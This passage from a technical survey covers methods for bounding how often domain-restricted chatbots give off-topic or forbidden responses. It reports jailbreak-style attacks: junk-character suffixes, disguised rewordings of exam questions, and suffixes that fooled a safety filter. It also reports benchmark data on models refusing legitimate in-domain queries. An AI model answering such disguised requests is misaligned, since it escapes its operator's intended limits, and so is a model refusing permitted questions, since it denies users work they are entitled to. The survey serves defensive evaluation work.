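# Inference-time methods for bounding out-of-domain behaviour of language models

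## How language models leave their assigned domain

A language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Companies and public bodies often take a general model, trained on a large part of the web, and use it for one narrow purpose, such as answering health questions or tracking parcels. The model keeps everything else it learned in training, and users can often get it to respond on other subjects. Inference-time methods for bounding out-of-domain behaviour are algorithms that run while the model is answering and put an upper limit on the probability of responses outside the use its operator intended.

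*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a health-advice chatbot that declines a request for help with tax fraud, but provides a five-point plan when the user adds a few junk characters to the end of the same request. In a real incident, the British parcel firm DPD took its chatbot offline after it swore at a customer and wrote a poem about how terrible the company was, according to PYMNTS's *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?*. The same article also covers a different kind of failure, in which Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after paying full price. The airline had no such policy, and in 2024 it lost the resulting case before a Canadian tribunal. Keeping a model inside its domain does not prevent errors like this one, because the answer was false but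 on topic.

Emde and colleagues mention several reasons for operators to care about a chatbot leaving its domain. Some users treat it as a free general assistant and run up the operator's computing bill. Operators can also have legal duties to verify a system, which is very hard if it will talk about anything. Other people provoke an embarrassing answer in order to publish it.

### The probability of a response

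A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Google's Gemma 2 models, which Emde and colleagues use in some of their experiments, have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The prompt, written x, is everything the model receives before it answers, usually the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) followed by the user's message. The response, written y, is the text the model generates. To generate it, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end.

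The probability of a whole response, also called its likelihood, is therefore a product with one factor per token:

L(y | x) = l(y₁ | x) × l(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × l(y_N | y₁ … y_N₋₁, x)

Here l is the model's probability for the next token, given the prompt and the tokens already written, and N is the length of the response.

A model given the prompt "I have a headache, what should I do?" might respond "Drink water", which counts as three tokens: "Drink", "water" and the end marker. If the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in turn, the likelihood of the response is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09, so about nine runs in a hundred with this prompt would produce exactly this response. If the prompt is instead "Repeat after me: drink water", each probability might rise to 0.98, and the likelihood of the same response becomes 0.94, even though the model hasn't changed. An attacker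 who can only type into the chat window works the same way, by looking for a prompt x that makes a desired response y likely.

Likelihoods shrink quickly with length. Even an ordinary 100-token answer can have a likelihood of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, which is the result if every token had probability 0.5. Papers therefore use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (in base 2, the first example comes to −2.32 − 1 − 0.15 = −3.47). A tiny probability for one forbidden text is, by itself, weak evidence that the model won't give the forbidden advice, because the same advice can be worded in an enormous number of ways.

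### Three meanings of "out of domain"

The phrase "out of domain" has three uses that are easy to confuse, and its abbreviation, OOD, also stands for "out of distribution".

A response can be out of domain because it falls outside the deployer's purpose. For example, a love poem from a medical chatbot is out of domain regardless of its quality.

A text can also be outside the training data of the base model, the capable general model that proposes the responses. Engineers worry about this because a model may behave unreliably on material unlike anything it was trained on. For a model trained on the web, though, whether a text is outside the training data has little to do with whether it serves the deployer's purpose. The responses a deployer most wants to prevent tend to be ones the base model learned thoroughly. For example, a medical chatbot can write a love poem because the web is full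 of love poems.

Finally, a text can be outside the training data of the guide model. Emde and colleagues train this second, usually smaller model only on in-domain text and use it to check responses. They trained their guide for medical questions mainly on about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs on biomedical research. A fluent paragraph about geography is unlike any of these pairs, so the guide should give it a very low probability.

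Work on certification, meaning proofs that a system's behaviour stays within some limit, mostly uses "out of domain" to mean outside the deployer's purpose, but it detects such responses using the guide's training data. The two criteria can therefore give different results. For example, a sound answer about a rare disease may serve the deployer's purpose but still be classified as out of domain because none of the guide's 200,000 training pairs cover that disease.

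### Drawing the line

A deployer must define which responses are bad before anyone can bound their probability. Emde and colleagues divide all possible token sequences into three sets. The target domain contains the responses the deployer wants, the forbidden set contains the responses worth preventing, and the third set contains the remaining sequences, which are harmless and not covered by the guarantee.

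All of these sets contain responses, not questions, so a medical chatbot that declines to answer a question about tax fraud has not produced a forbidden response.

Most deployers find the target domain easier to define than the forbidden set, because they know what the chatbot is for. To decide what goes into the forbidden set, Emde and colleagues propose asking whether an adversary would have any motive to elicit a candidate response, and whether the response could harm users, the deployer or third parties. They apply these questions to three texts that a medical chatbot might produce.

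- An easy recipe for tax fraud. People would want it, and it harms society. It belongs in the forbidden set.
- A love poem. It looks innocent, but users often ask language models for poetry, and serving them costs the operator computing capacity. A deployer might reasonably forbid it.
- "The sky is blue", repeated three times. It is clearly off topic, nobody has much reason to extract it and it hurts no one. It can stay in the remainder.

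The love poem shows how much the choice of forbidden outputs is a business decision. An operator with spare capacity could allow poetry, and the system's certificate would then not cover poems. Anyone judging a certified system needs to check what its forbidden set contains before considering how small the certified bound is.

Keeping a remainder is also useful in practice, because junk text can dominate a worst case, and Emde and colleagues report the worst case over the forbidden responses they test. In their experiment on computer-science news, some sequences repeated phrases such as "Nanaimo British Columbia", which no one would misuse a chatbot to obtain. These sequences had the highest likelihoods under both the base model and the guide. For this dataset, they reported the 99.99th percentile instead of the true maximum. That choice is defensible, but readers of the certificate need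 to know about it.

Nobody can list everything in a forbidden set, so Emde and colleagues use a finite collection in its place. For the medical chatbot, this consists of general-knowledge questions and answers from a public reading-comprehension dataset, with the medical categories removed. The forbidden material is therefore very different from the target domain. Real deployers may need much finer distinctions. For example, a clinic's appointment-booking assistant may have to turn away questions about nutrition and diagnosis that a general health chatbot is meant to answer.

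### How often purpose-specific chatbots answer anyway

The booking assistant comes from *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026), the most direct measurement of the problem. The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 purpose-specific chatbots, each setting out the chatbot's role, what it should handle, what it must refuse, rules for resisting manipulation, a fallback reply and some worked examples. They ran the chatbots on 20 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and six closed commercial ones.

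Each chatbot received three kinds of query. ChatGPT-5 generated the in-domain queries, 50 per chatbot, and three human annotators checked them. The direct out-of-domain queries were 3,351 factual multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark. For the disguised queries, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rewrote each exam question to look like it belonged to the chatbot's domain, without changing its content. About 99% of the rewritten questions kept the same answer as the original. In one example, the booking assistant declines to convert 8 2/4 to an improper fraction, but replies 17/2 when the question is rewritten as a request to classify "Ms. Johnson's mixed-number transaction" for a compliance audit.

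The table gives results in English for nine of the models, as percentages.

| Model | In-domain queries accepted | Direct out-of-domain queries refused | Disguised out-of-domain queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
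| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7 | 94.2 | 18.2 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |

Across the twelve open-weight models in the main comparison, the average refusal rate fell from about 70% on direct queries to about 26% on disguised ones. The strongest closed models did far better, though Claude Opus 4.1 still answered about one in twenty disguised queries. Mistral's refusal rates were good, but it also refused more than a quarter of the legitimate questions. Unusually, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of the disguised queries but answered nearly all the direct ones.

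A single failure can also make later ones more likely. In a follow-up experiment with a human-resources assistant, Lei and colleagues first let each model answer one disguised query and then continued the conversation. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% on direct queries and from 68.9% to 2.8% on disguised ones. Mistral still refused almost all direct queries, but its refusal rate on disguised ones fell from 92.9% to 29.2%.

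Lei and colleagues also conclude that models which reason at length before answering are easier to fool with disguised queries. Their figures only partly support this. Among the Qwen-3 models, the average refusal rate on direct queries falls from 74% to 50% in English when reasoning is switched on. On disguised queries it rises slightly, from 18% to 23%, because two models improved a great deal while most of the others got worse.

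These rates don't predict how often a live service would fail, because few customers paste exam questions into a parcel chatbot, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so a current one may well do better. But the attack was also mild, since one model wrote the disguises by following a fixed recipe. Lei and colleagues used a further rewording, whose details they withheld, to get even ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to step outside their assigned roles.

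Two simple remedies add text after the user's message. The first tells the model to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and then respond. It raised Llama-3.3's refusal of disguised queries from 4.2% to 85.4%, while acceptance of legitimate questions fell only from 99.6% to 98.3%. Other models lost far more legitimate questions. Gemma-3's acceptance fell from 73.7% to 37.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 96.7% to 56.6%. Mistral, tested in Hindi, accepted fewer than one in five. The second remedy asks the model to restate the user's query in its shortest form before responding. It reduced acceptance of legitimate questions less on most models, but was also less effective against disguised queries on several. GPT-5's refusal of disguised queries rose from 63.4% to 74.5%, and Llama-3.3's rose only to 37.1%. A deployer could not have predicted which remedy would work on which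 model.

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) covers a related task, in which software sorts short user requests into a fixed list of intents and should notice when a request fits none of them. On CLINC150, a standard benchmark for this task, RoBERTa, an older and smaller model fine-tuned for the job, caught 58.1% of the requests that fitted no intent. Claude did much better, catching 85.6%, but still missed about one in seven.

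### Test results and bounds

To keep a chatbot on topic, operators usually instruct it, rely on its training to refuse, or screen its inputs or outputs with a classifier. All three help, and many deployments combine them. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes the help desk that the Protein Data Bank, an archive of molecular structures, runs for scientists who submit data. A short call to a language model first labels each message on-topic or off-topic. For messages that pass, the system prompt tells the answering model to say when the documentation does not cover the question.

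The instructions and the user's message are both tokens in x, and the probabilities depend on both together. Nothing in the computation caps how far the user's message can shift them. The instructions can also contain mistakes. *PVDetector* (2026) includes a travel-planning chatbot's system prompt that has a long list of banned subjects but opens by calling the chatbot a "specialized culinary assistant", apparently left over from the recipe chatbot printed just before it.

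Refusal training changes the model's parameters so that refusals become likely on the training prompts and possibly on similar ones. Developers find out how far the effect extends by testing the model. Emde and colleagues point out that existing guardrails are supported only by empirical evidence against known attacks, and that users have circumvented many of them soon after release.

A classifier that reads the user's message can be fooled by a disguised request, just as the chatbot can. One that reads only the finished response blocks certain texts whatever the prompt was, so no prompt can get those texts through. But it will wrongly pass some forbidden texts, nobody has a list of them, and it doesn't limit how likely a clever prompt can make them. Such mistakes are common in a related task. *CompliBench* (2026) tests language models as judges that look for breaches of company guidelines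 in customer-service dialogues. GPT-5 was very good at recognising compliant turns but noticeably worse at catching violations, and most of the models tested showed the same gap.

A test score bounds a model's failure rate only for questions drawn from the same source as the test. If a chatbot refused all 3,351 of the direct exam questions, standard statistics would put its failure rate on further questions from that source below about 0.09%, with 95% confidence. That bound would not cover an attack, because the attacker chooses the source. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 98.9% of the questions in their plain form but 37.3% of the same questions when they were reworded.

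A bound is a statement that, for every prompt in a stated class, the probability of a given response is at most some number. It has to concern probability because a language model normally gives every token a probability above zero, so no response is impossible under plain sampling. It also has to come from how the system works, since no one can test every prompt.

Methods that aim at such bounds act at inference time (sometimes called "test time"), when a finished model is run to get an answer, rather than during training, when developers are still adjusting its parameters. System prompts and classifiers also act at inference time, so a method that acts then does not necessarily offer a guarantee. In Emde and colleagues' method, the unchanged base model proposes a response. A check compares the probabilities that the base model and a second model, the guide model, assign to that response,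 and then releases or withholds it. The base model and the check together form the certified system, which the user talks to. The guarantee covers only this combination, so anyone who can reach the base model directly can get it to leave its domain as easily as before.

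## Choosing which prompts a guarantee covers

A deployer who wants to limit out-of-domain responses has to choose which prompts the limit covers. Let F be the set of forbidden responses, and let b(x) be the probability that the system's response to prompt x is in F. Researchers have produced four kinds of guarantee about b(x) and similar quantities, each with a limit ε.

- One prompt: b(x₀) ≤ ε. A user who sends exactly the text x₀ gets a forbidden response with probability at most ε.
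- A neighbourhood: b(x) ≤ ε for every x with d(x, x₀) ≤ r. The function d measures how much two prompts differ, for example by counting inserted tokens, and r is a chosen radius. The limit holds for x₀ and for every variant within the radius.
- A distribution: the average of b(x), over prompts x drawn at random from a distribution D, is at most ε. Some individual prompts may do far worse.
- The whole prompt space: b(x) ≤ ε for every x. Nobody can write a prompt that pushes the probability above ε.

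An invented medical chatbot shows how far apart these can be. Suppose the forbidden responses are explanations of tax fraud.

| Prompt | Probability of a forbidden response | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary health questions | 0 | 99.9% |
| A plain request for help with tax fraud | 0.001 | 0.09% |
| The same request followed by a few junk characters | 0.6 | 0.01% |
| An instruction to repeat a tax-fraud plan word for word | 0.95 | None so far |

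For the plain request, ε = 0.001 is a correct guarantee. In a neighbourhood that includes the junk characters, ε cannot be lower than 0.6, and over the whole prompt space it cannot be lower than 0.95. The average over current messages is about 0.00006. If the junk characters become popular enough to appear in one message in a hundred, the average rises to about 0.006, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

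An average failure rate limits how common bad prompts can be. If it is at most 0.0001, prompts that fail more than one time in a hundred make up at most 1% of the traffic. But an attacker needs only one such prompt, and the average doesn't identify which prompts they are.

### One prompt

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful response to a fixed prompt. The method also applies to out-of-domain responses, because it needs only a way to label a response as acceptable or not.

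They start from a standard statistical tool, the Clopper-Pearson interval of 1934. An evaluator fixes the prompt and the sampling settings, generates n responses independently, and labels each one with a classifier, a word list or a human reader. If k of the responses are forbidden, the lower limit p_L and the upper limit p_U on the true probability solve these equations:

Σ (i from k to n) C(n, i) × p_L^i × (1 − p_L)^(n−i) = α/2

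Σ (i from 0 to k) C(n, i) × p_U^i × (1 − p_U)^(n−i) = α/2

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n, and 1 − α is the confidence level, often 95%. The upper limit, p_U, is the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is α/2. The interval from p_L to p_U contains the true probability with confidence at least 1 − α. The theorem that proves this requires independent responses from an unchanged model, but no knowledge of the model's internals.

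When none of the responses is forbidden, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to 1 − (α/2)^(1/n). At 95% confidence, a hundred clean responses give an upper limit of about 3.6%. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million takes about 3.7 million clean responses.

Nazeri and colleagues tested this using only 1,000 generated tokens per setting. They asked Microsoft's Phi-4 for the ingredients of an explosive and counted a response as harmful if it named any of three acids. No sampled response did. The upper limit on the rate of harmful responses was about 26% in most settings, which corresponds to a sample of roughly a dozen responses. For Llama 3.2, a smaller model given a similar request, the upper limits were between 3.8% and 5.2%.

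The paper contributes a better lower limit on the probability of a harmful response. All possible responses to a prompt form a tree that branches at each token. The algorithm expands the branches that look most likely to turn harmful, judging by the model's internal activations. When it reaches a harmful beginning, it adds that branch's probability to a total. This total can never exceed the true probability, even if the search misses most of the tree, so the limit needs no confidence level.

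For Llama 3.2, the search found a lower limit of up to 6 × 10⁻⁷, where plain sampling gave zero. The true probability in that setting therefore lies between 0.00006% and about 5%, though the upper limit holds only with 95% confidence. A lower limit can't certify that a system is safe, but it can refute an operator's claim of a smaller ε. The search also produces actual harmful responses. For Phi-4, several began with "IAA", a low-probability token that was still among the ten most likely.

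The results depend on the prompt and on settings such as temperature, which controls how often the model draws unlikely tokens. In the Llama 3.2 experiment, the lower limit fell from about 10⁻⁷ or more at temperatures of 0.8 and 1.0 to 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ at 0.2. An operator who changes the temperature or adds a word to the prompt needs a new measurement. A single-prompt bound is therefore useful for auditing a known attack or a prompt that never varies, but it gives a public chatbot very little protection.

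### Prompts close to a given prompt

Many attacks keep the original request and add text to it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, an early method for covering all such additions up to a certain length. It relies on a filter that labels a prompt safe or harmful.

Suppose an attacker may append up to d tokens to a harmful prompt P. The procedure runs the filter on the whole message, then on the message with its last token erased, then with its last two erased, and so on up to d. If the filter flags any version, the procedure rejects the message. An attacker who appended 12 tokens gains nothing when d is 20, because the version with 12 tokens erased is P.

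In symbols, for every suffix s of at most d tokens:

average detection of P + s by erase-and-check ≥ average detection of P by the filter

Both averages are taken over the same harmful prompts. The guarantee holds regardless of how the attacker found the suffix. A deployer can compute the certified detection rate by testing the filter on ordinary harmful prompts, without running any attacks.

Kumar and colleagues built one filter by prompting Llama 2, which caught 92% of 520 harmful prompts, and another by fine-tuning DistilBERT, a much smaller model, which caught all of 120 test prompts. These detection rates are also the certified rates. When they attacked the unprotected DistilBERT filter with 20-token suffixes, it labelled every harmful prompt as safe.

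The computation required depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. For a 20-token message and at most six added tokens, the filter has to check 7 versions if the additions come at the end, 106 if they form one block anywhere in the message, and 60,460 if they can be scattered. In the experiments with scattered tokens, the DistilBERT version took 0.32 seconds per prompt for two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. Checking more versions also creates more chances to reject a safe message. Both filters still accepted at least 97% of safe prompts when additions came only at the end, but Llama 2's accuracy fell faster when they could appear anywhere.

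A deployer could replace erase-and-check's harmfulness filter with one that recognises off-topic requests. The method would then certify that added tokens cannot hide a request the filter would otherwise catch. It would not cover the disguised exam questions of Lei and colleagues, because their rewriting model changed the wording throughout and erasing a few tokens would not restore the original question.

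SmoothLLM, a defence that Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses random edits instead. It makes N copies of the incoming prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and has the model answer each copy. A classifier labels each answer as a jailbreak (a response that gets past the model's safety training) or not, and SmoothLLM returns one of the answers with the majority label. The idea is that changing a few characters in a junk suffix usually stops it from working.

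The original certificate assumed that changing k or more characters of a suffix always stops the attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this is rarely true. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the attack success rate fell quickly as they changed more characters, but their fitted curve levelled off at about 1.3% instead of zero. They therefore call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if a randomly edited prompt with at least k changed suffix characters has at most probability ε of causing a jailbreak.

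Let X be the number of random changes that land in the suffix, and let a be the probability that one edited copy fails to cause a jailbreak. Their theorem has two parts:

a ≥ (1 − ε) × P(X ≥ k)

P(defence succeeds) = Σ (t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N) C(N, t) × a^t × (1 − a)^(N−t)

The second line is the probability that at least half of the N copies are harmless. In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of which are the attack suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters. The measured curve gives k = 6 for ε = 0.05. The probability that at least six of the 24 changes hit the suffix is 0.978, so a is at least 0.93. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies to reach a 95% chance of stopping the attack, though three would be enough by their formula.

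The weak point is the value of ε, because the fitted curve averages over many suffixes while the definition applies to each one. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix survives editing one time in twenty, or that one suffix in twenty nearly always survives. In the second case, adding copies would not stop the surviving suffixes, and an attacker could keep searching until they found one. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the random edits, and they report that PAIR, an attack that rewords a request in ordinary language, survives editing better than junk suffixes do. Their certificate covers attacks that resemble the tested ones, so it is weaker than a guarantee for every prompt within a radius.

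### Prompts drawn from a distribution

An evaluator can also describe the expected prompts as a probability distribution and bound the average error rate across that distribution. The three methods below do this for different kinds of error.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) bounds the behaviour of the model itself. It is a programming language for describing distributions of prompts and testing a model on them. The user defines a graph, for example one whose nodes are harmful questions and whose edges link questions with similar meanings. The program picks a random path through the graph and turns it into a conversation with one question per turn. It repeats this independently N times and counts how often the model behaves acceptably. A Clopper-Pearson interval then bounds the probability of acceptable behaviour over the whole distribution.

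The confidence interval uses the same formula as for a single prompt, but each trial draws a new random prompt as well as a new random response. The interval is valid if the draws are independent and all come from the stated distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues use it mainly to expose failures. With 95% confidence, Qwen-3 with 4 billion parameters had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information on prompts from one adversarial distribution. The image-reading model Qwen-VL gave unsafe or incorrect driving advice at least 90% of the time in scenarios with right turns in the rain.

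To apply Lumos to a medical chatbot, a deployer could build a graph of off-topic subjects and ways to ask about them. The resulting bound would cover a prompt drawn at random from that graph, but an attacker has no reason to choose prompts at random or to stay within the graph.

Conformal methods bound a different error. They compare a new case with a set of known ones and measure how unusual it is. Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, use this approach to detect out-of-domain queries to specialised models, on the theory that a model's answers are sturdier on subjects it was trained for. Their algorithm has these steps:

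1. The model answers the query normally.
2. The software switches off some of the most active neurons (computing units) in one layer of the model, five at a time up to thirty, and the model answers again after each step.
3. Another language model compares the answers. The share of the layer's neurons that were off when the meaning first changed is the dropout tolerance, and the query's score is 1 minus this share.
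4. The software compares the score with those of n calibration queries, which are known to be in domain. The p-value is (the number of calibration scores at least as high + 1) / (n + 1).
5. It repeats this for three layers and merges the p-values, for example by doubling their mean. If the result is below a threshold ε, the system labels the query out of domain.

If three of 99 calibration queries score at least as high as the new query, the p-value is 4/100. A single-layer version with a threshold of 0.05 would flag the new query.

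By the theorem, an in-domain query gets flagged with probability at most ε if that query and the calibration queries are independent draws from the same distribution. This is because a new in-domain query is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it rarely lands among the most unusual few. Doubling the mean of the p-values from the three layers preserves the limit even when those p-values depend on each other.

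The guarantee protects legitimate users from false alarms. It doesn't limit how many out-of-domain queries get through, because the theorem doesn't involve them. Gupta and colleagues separately measured how well the method distinguishes out-of-domain queries, using AUROC, the probability that a random out-of-domain query looks more unusual than a random in-domain one. For an eye-care model, the AUROC was 0.83 against questions about COVID-19 and 0.91 against general medical exam questions. For a mental-health model, it was 0.95 and 0.96. The method is also slow, since a single query can require well over a dozen extra answers.

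Even the false-alarm rate, which the method is supposed to guarantee, exceeded ε in measurements of the mental-health model at some of the higher thresholds. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to calibration data that did not represent the training distribution well enough. A deployment would have the same problem if the calibration queries came from a textbook and the users' questions did not.

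The third kind of error comes from a judge, a language model that decides whether a response to a prompt is acceptable. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds how often such a judge is wrong. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and PAC-Bayes bounds combine a model's error on labelled examples with a penalty for its complexity, so a deployer can use the same examples for training and certification.

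The procedure starts with an existing safety judge and fine-tunes a very small set of additional parameters on n labelled prompt-response pairs. The software then rounds and compresses these parameters into as few bits as possible. Let R̂ be the judge's error rate on the n pairs, R its true error rate, and K the complexity penalty, which is roughly 0.69 times the number of bits. With probability at least 1 − β over the choice of the pairs:

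R ≤ min over λ > 0 of [1 − exp(−(λR̂ + K + ln((2 + √(2n))/β)) / n)] / [1 − exp(−λ/n)]

The software sets λ, which has no meaning of its own, to the value that gives the lowest bound. Using few bits matters because a short description leaves little room for memorising the training examples.

In one configuration of Llama Guard, Lamb and colleagues reduced the description from 576 bits to 80 by storing a single scaling factor for the whole model instead of one per layer. If a judge is wrong on 10% of 10,000 training pairs, the formula with β = 0.05 bounds its true error rate at about 21% for a 576-bit description and about 14% for an 80-bit one. In the experiments, sharing the scaling factor gave the tightest bound in all 40 combinations of model, dataset and type of error.

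A deployer can use such a judge to screen a chatbot's responses. Letting a forbidden response through counts as an error, so a 14% bound on the judge's errors also limits how often the chatbot produces a forbidden response that the judge then passes. This limit is loose for most purposes. It also assumes that the chatbot's parameters, sampling procedure, system prompt and distribution of users' prompts stay the same between certification and use. If any of these changes, the deployer has to compute the certificate again. The prompts may include attacks, but only if future attacks come from the same distribution.

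Other detectors use similar ideas but don't bound their errors. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes T3, which learns what safe prompts look like and flags anything unusual. It converts each prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, compares their positions with those of about 40,000 safe examples, and fits a statistical model to the results. In a standard test, one version caught 95% of the offensive posts while flagging 2% of safe text, compared with 75% for the best competing method. The theory behind T3 gives the expected values of its measurements when new prompts and safe examples come from the same distribution, but it doesn't give an error rate for the threshold that separates safe from unsafe.

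*PROOD* (Tint, 2025) includes the chatbot's response in the comparison, because an obfuscated prompt often produces a clear response. A language model writes 200 example prompts that fit a forbidden category and 200 that don't, the chatbot answers them, and PROOD fits a bell-shaped distribution to each group. It then computes which distribution a new prompt and response fit better. On a set of adversarial prompts, it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.934, against 0.871 for the next best method. PROOD's thresholds of 99% and 1% are probabilities under the two fitted distributions, not guarantees. If the probability has crossed neither threshold after 20 response tokens, PROOD accepts the conversation by default.

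### When the prompts change

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, shows what can happen when prompts no longer come from the distribution used to set a threshold. The study concerns wrong answers rather than out-of-domain ones, but the statistics are the same. Shen asked eleven small models to answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence as a number. The system gives the answer if the confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the question to a human.

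To certify a threshold, Shen takes 200 calibration questions, counts the errors among those the system would answer, and computes an upper Clopper-Pearson limit on their error rate. Shen also corrects for trying several thresholds on the same questions. If future questions are drawn independently from the same distribution, the error rate among answered questions stays below the target with 95% confidence.

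Shen set a target error rate of 20% and tested models on grade-school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and questions designed to attract common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Only two models qualified for a certificate on ARC, Qwen2.5-14B with a measured error rate of 8.1% and Qwen2.5-7B with 10.8%. Shen then applied the ARC thresholds for five models to TruthfulQA.

| Model | Qualified for a certificate on ARC | TruthfulQA questions answered | Error rate on these (target 20%) |
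|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Yes | 99.8% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 99.8% | 30.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | No | 99.4% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 95.9% | 49.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 14.4% | 50.6% |

All five models missed the target, by between 1.3 and 30.6 percentage points. The two misses of about 30 points came from models that had never qualified for a certificate, so they show how poorly an ordinary tuned threshold can transfer. Among models that had qualified, the largest miss was 10.8 points, which is still more than half the size of the target. The system's output would have given the operator no sign of it.

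The theorem's assumption no longer held in any of these cases, so they do not contradict it. The models' stated confidence also barely changed on the harder questions. Median confidence was between 80% and 100% across all models and both tests, so most thresholds let nearly everything through.

Adjusting the confidence scores separately for each test lowered Gemma 3 12B's error rate to 20.9%, but the model then answered only about a third of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B's error rate stayed at about 50%. The adjustment also needs labelled questions from the new test, and an operator rarely has labelled examples of an attack before it happens.

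Shen changed the questions without trying to cause errors. An attacker would try, and could repeat a successful prompt as often as desired.

### Every prompt

A guarantee that covers every possible prompt removes the need to predict what users will type, but it has to follow from how the system works, because a sample of prompts may not include the worst one.

Emde and colleagues define such guarantees one response at a time. Let M(y | x) be the probability that the certified system M gives the response y to the prompt x. The system has an atomic certificate ε_y for the response y if

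M(y | x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x.

This is the guarantee for the whole prompt space, with a forbidden set that contains only y. An ordinary model does poorly by this standard. In the earlier example, the model gave the response "Drink water" a probability of 0.94 under the prompt "Repeat after me: drink water", so any correct atomic certificate for that response must be at least 0.94, even though the response is unlikely under other prompts.

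A domain certificate covers a set of forbidden responses:

M(y | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every response y in F.

The tightest domain certificate ε that follows from the atomic certificates is the largest ε_y among the forbidden responses. If the forbidden set contained three responses, with atomic certificates of 10⁻¹², 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the domain certificate would be 10⁻⁷. In practice, a deployer computes the maximum over a finite test set of forbidden responses.

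A domain certificate limits the probability of each forbidden response separately, but b(x) is the total probability of all forbidden responses, including every wording of the same plan, and can be much larger than ε. Limiting the chance that the model gives any forbidden response requires a bound on their total probability.

Formal limits on a language-model system can come from measuring the finished system from outside or from changing the system. Chaudhary and colleagues describe statistical certification from independent samples as the only formal method they know for such systems, which is fair if it refers only to methods that measure from outside. Emde and colleagues change the system so that it releases a response only if the base model's probability for that response is not too far above a guide model's. Because the guide never sees the prompt, the resulting limit is the same for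 all prompts. Other algorithms get limits by changing how the model generates text.

A guarantee over the whole prompt space depends on the check running on every response and on the deployer having chosen the right forbidden set. It requires neither independent samples nor future prompts that resemble past ones. It does not determine how many legitimate answers the system will withhold. That number can only be defined for a distribution of legitimate questions, so the deployer still needs distributional statistics to judge whether the chatbot is useful.

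Anyone can choose the prompt x sent to a public chatbot, so only a bound over all prompts covers whatever they choose. Unusual prompts are a much smaller risk for a tool that receives messages from a fixed internal process, and an average over its real traffic may be more informative than a worst case that never occurs.

| Method | What it bounds | Which prompts it covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
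| Clopper-Pearson sampling, as used by Nazeri and colleagues | Probability of a harmful response | One prompt | Independent responses, fixed settings, correct labels |
| Tree search by Nazeri and colleagues | The same probability, from below only | One prompt | Fixed settings, correct labels |
| Erase-and-check | Share of harmful prompts detected | Harmful prompts with up to d added tokens | The filter detects the original prompts |
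| SmoothLLM certificate by Kumarappan and Mehrotra | Probability of stopping a jailbreak | Attacks with a (k, ε)-unstable suffix | Values of k and ε from tested attacks apply to new ones |
| Lumos | Probability of acceptable behaviour | Average over a programmed distribution | Independent draws; real prompts follow the distribution |
| Conformal detection by Gupta and colleagues | False alarms on in-domain queries | In-domain queries | New and calibration queries come from the same distribution |
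| PAC-Bayes certificate by Lamb and colleagues | A judge's error rate | Average over one chatbot's prompts and responses | Independent labelled pairs; unchanged chatbot and prompt distribution |
| Certified deferral by Shen | Error rate among answered questions | Average over questions like the calibration set | Independent questions from the same distribution |
| T3 and PROOD | No bound on detection errors | None | Not applicable |
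| Atomic certificate | Probability of one particular response | Every prompt | The check runs on every response |
| Domain certificate | Probability of each forbidden response separately | Every prompt | As above; the test set represents the forbidden set |

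## Rejecting responses by comparison with a guide model

Emde and colleagues obtain atomic certificates with an algorithm called VALID (Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal). It compares the probabilities that the base model L and the guide model G give to each response. The operator chooses two settings, the rejection threshold k and the maximum number of attempts T. For a prompt x, the algorithm has these steps:

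1. Draw a response y from L, given x.
2. Count the tokens in y, and call this number N.
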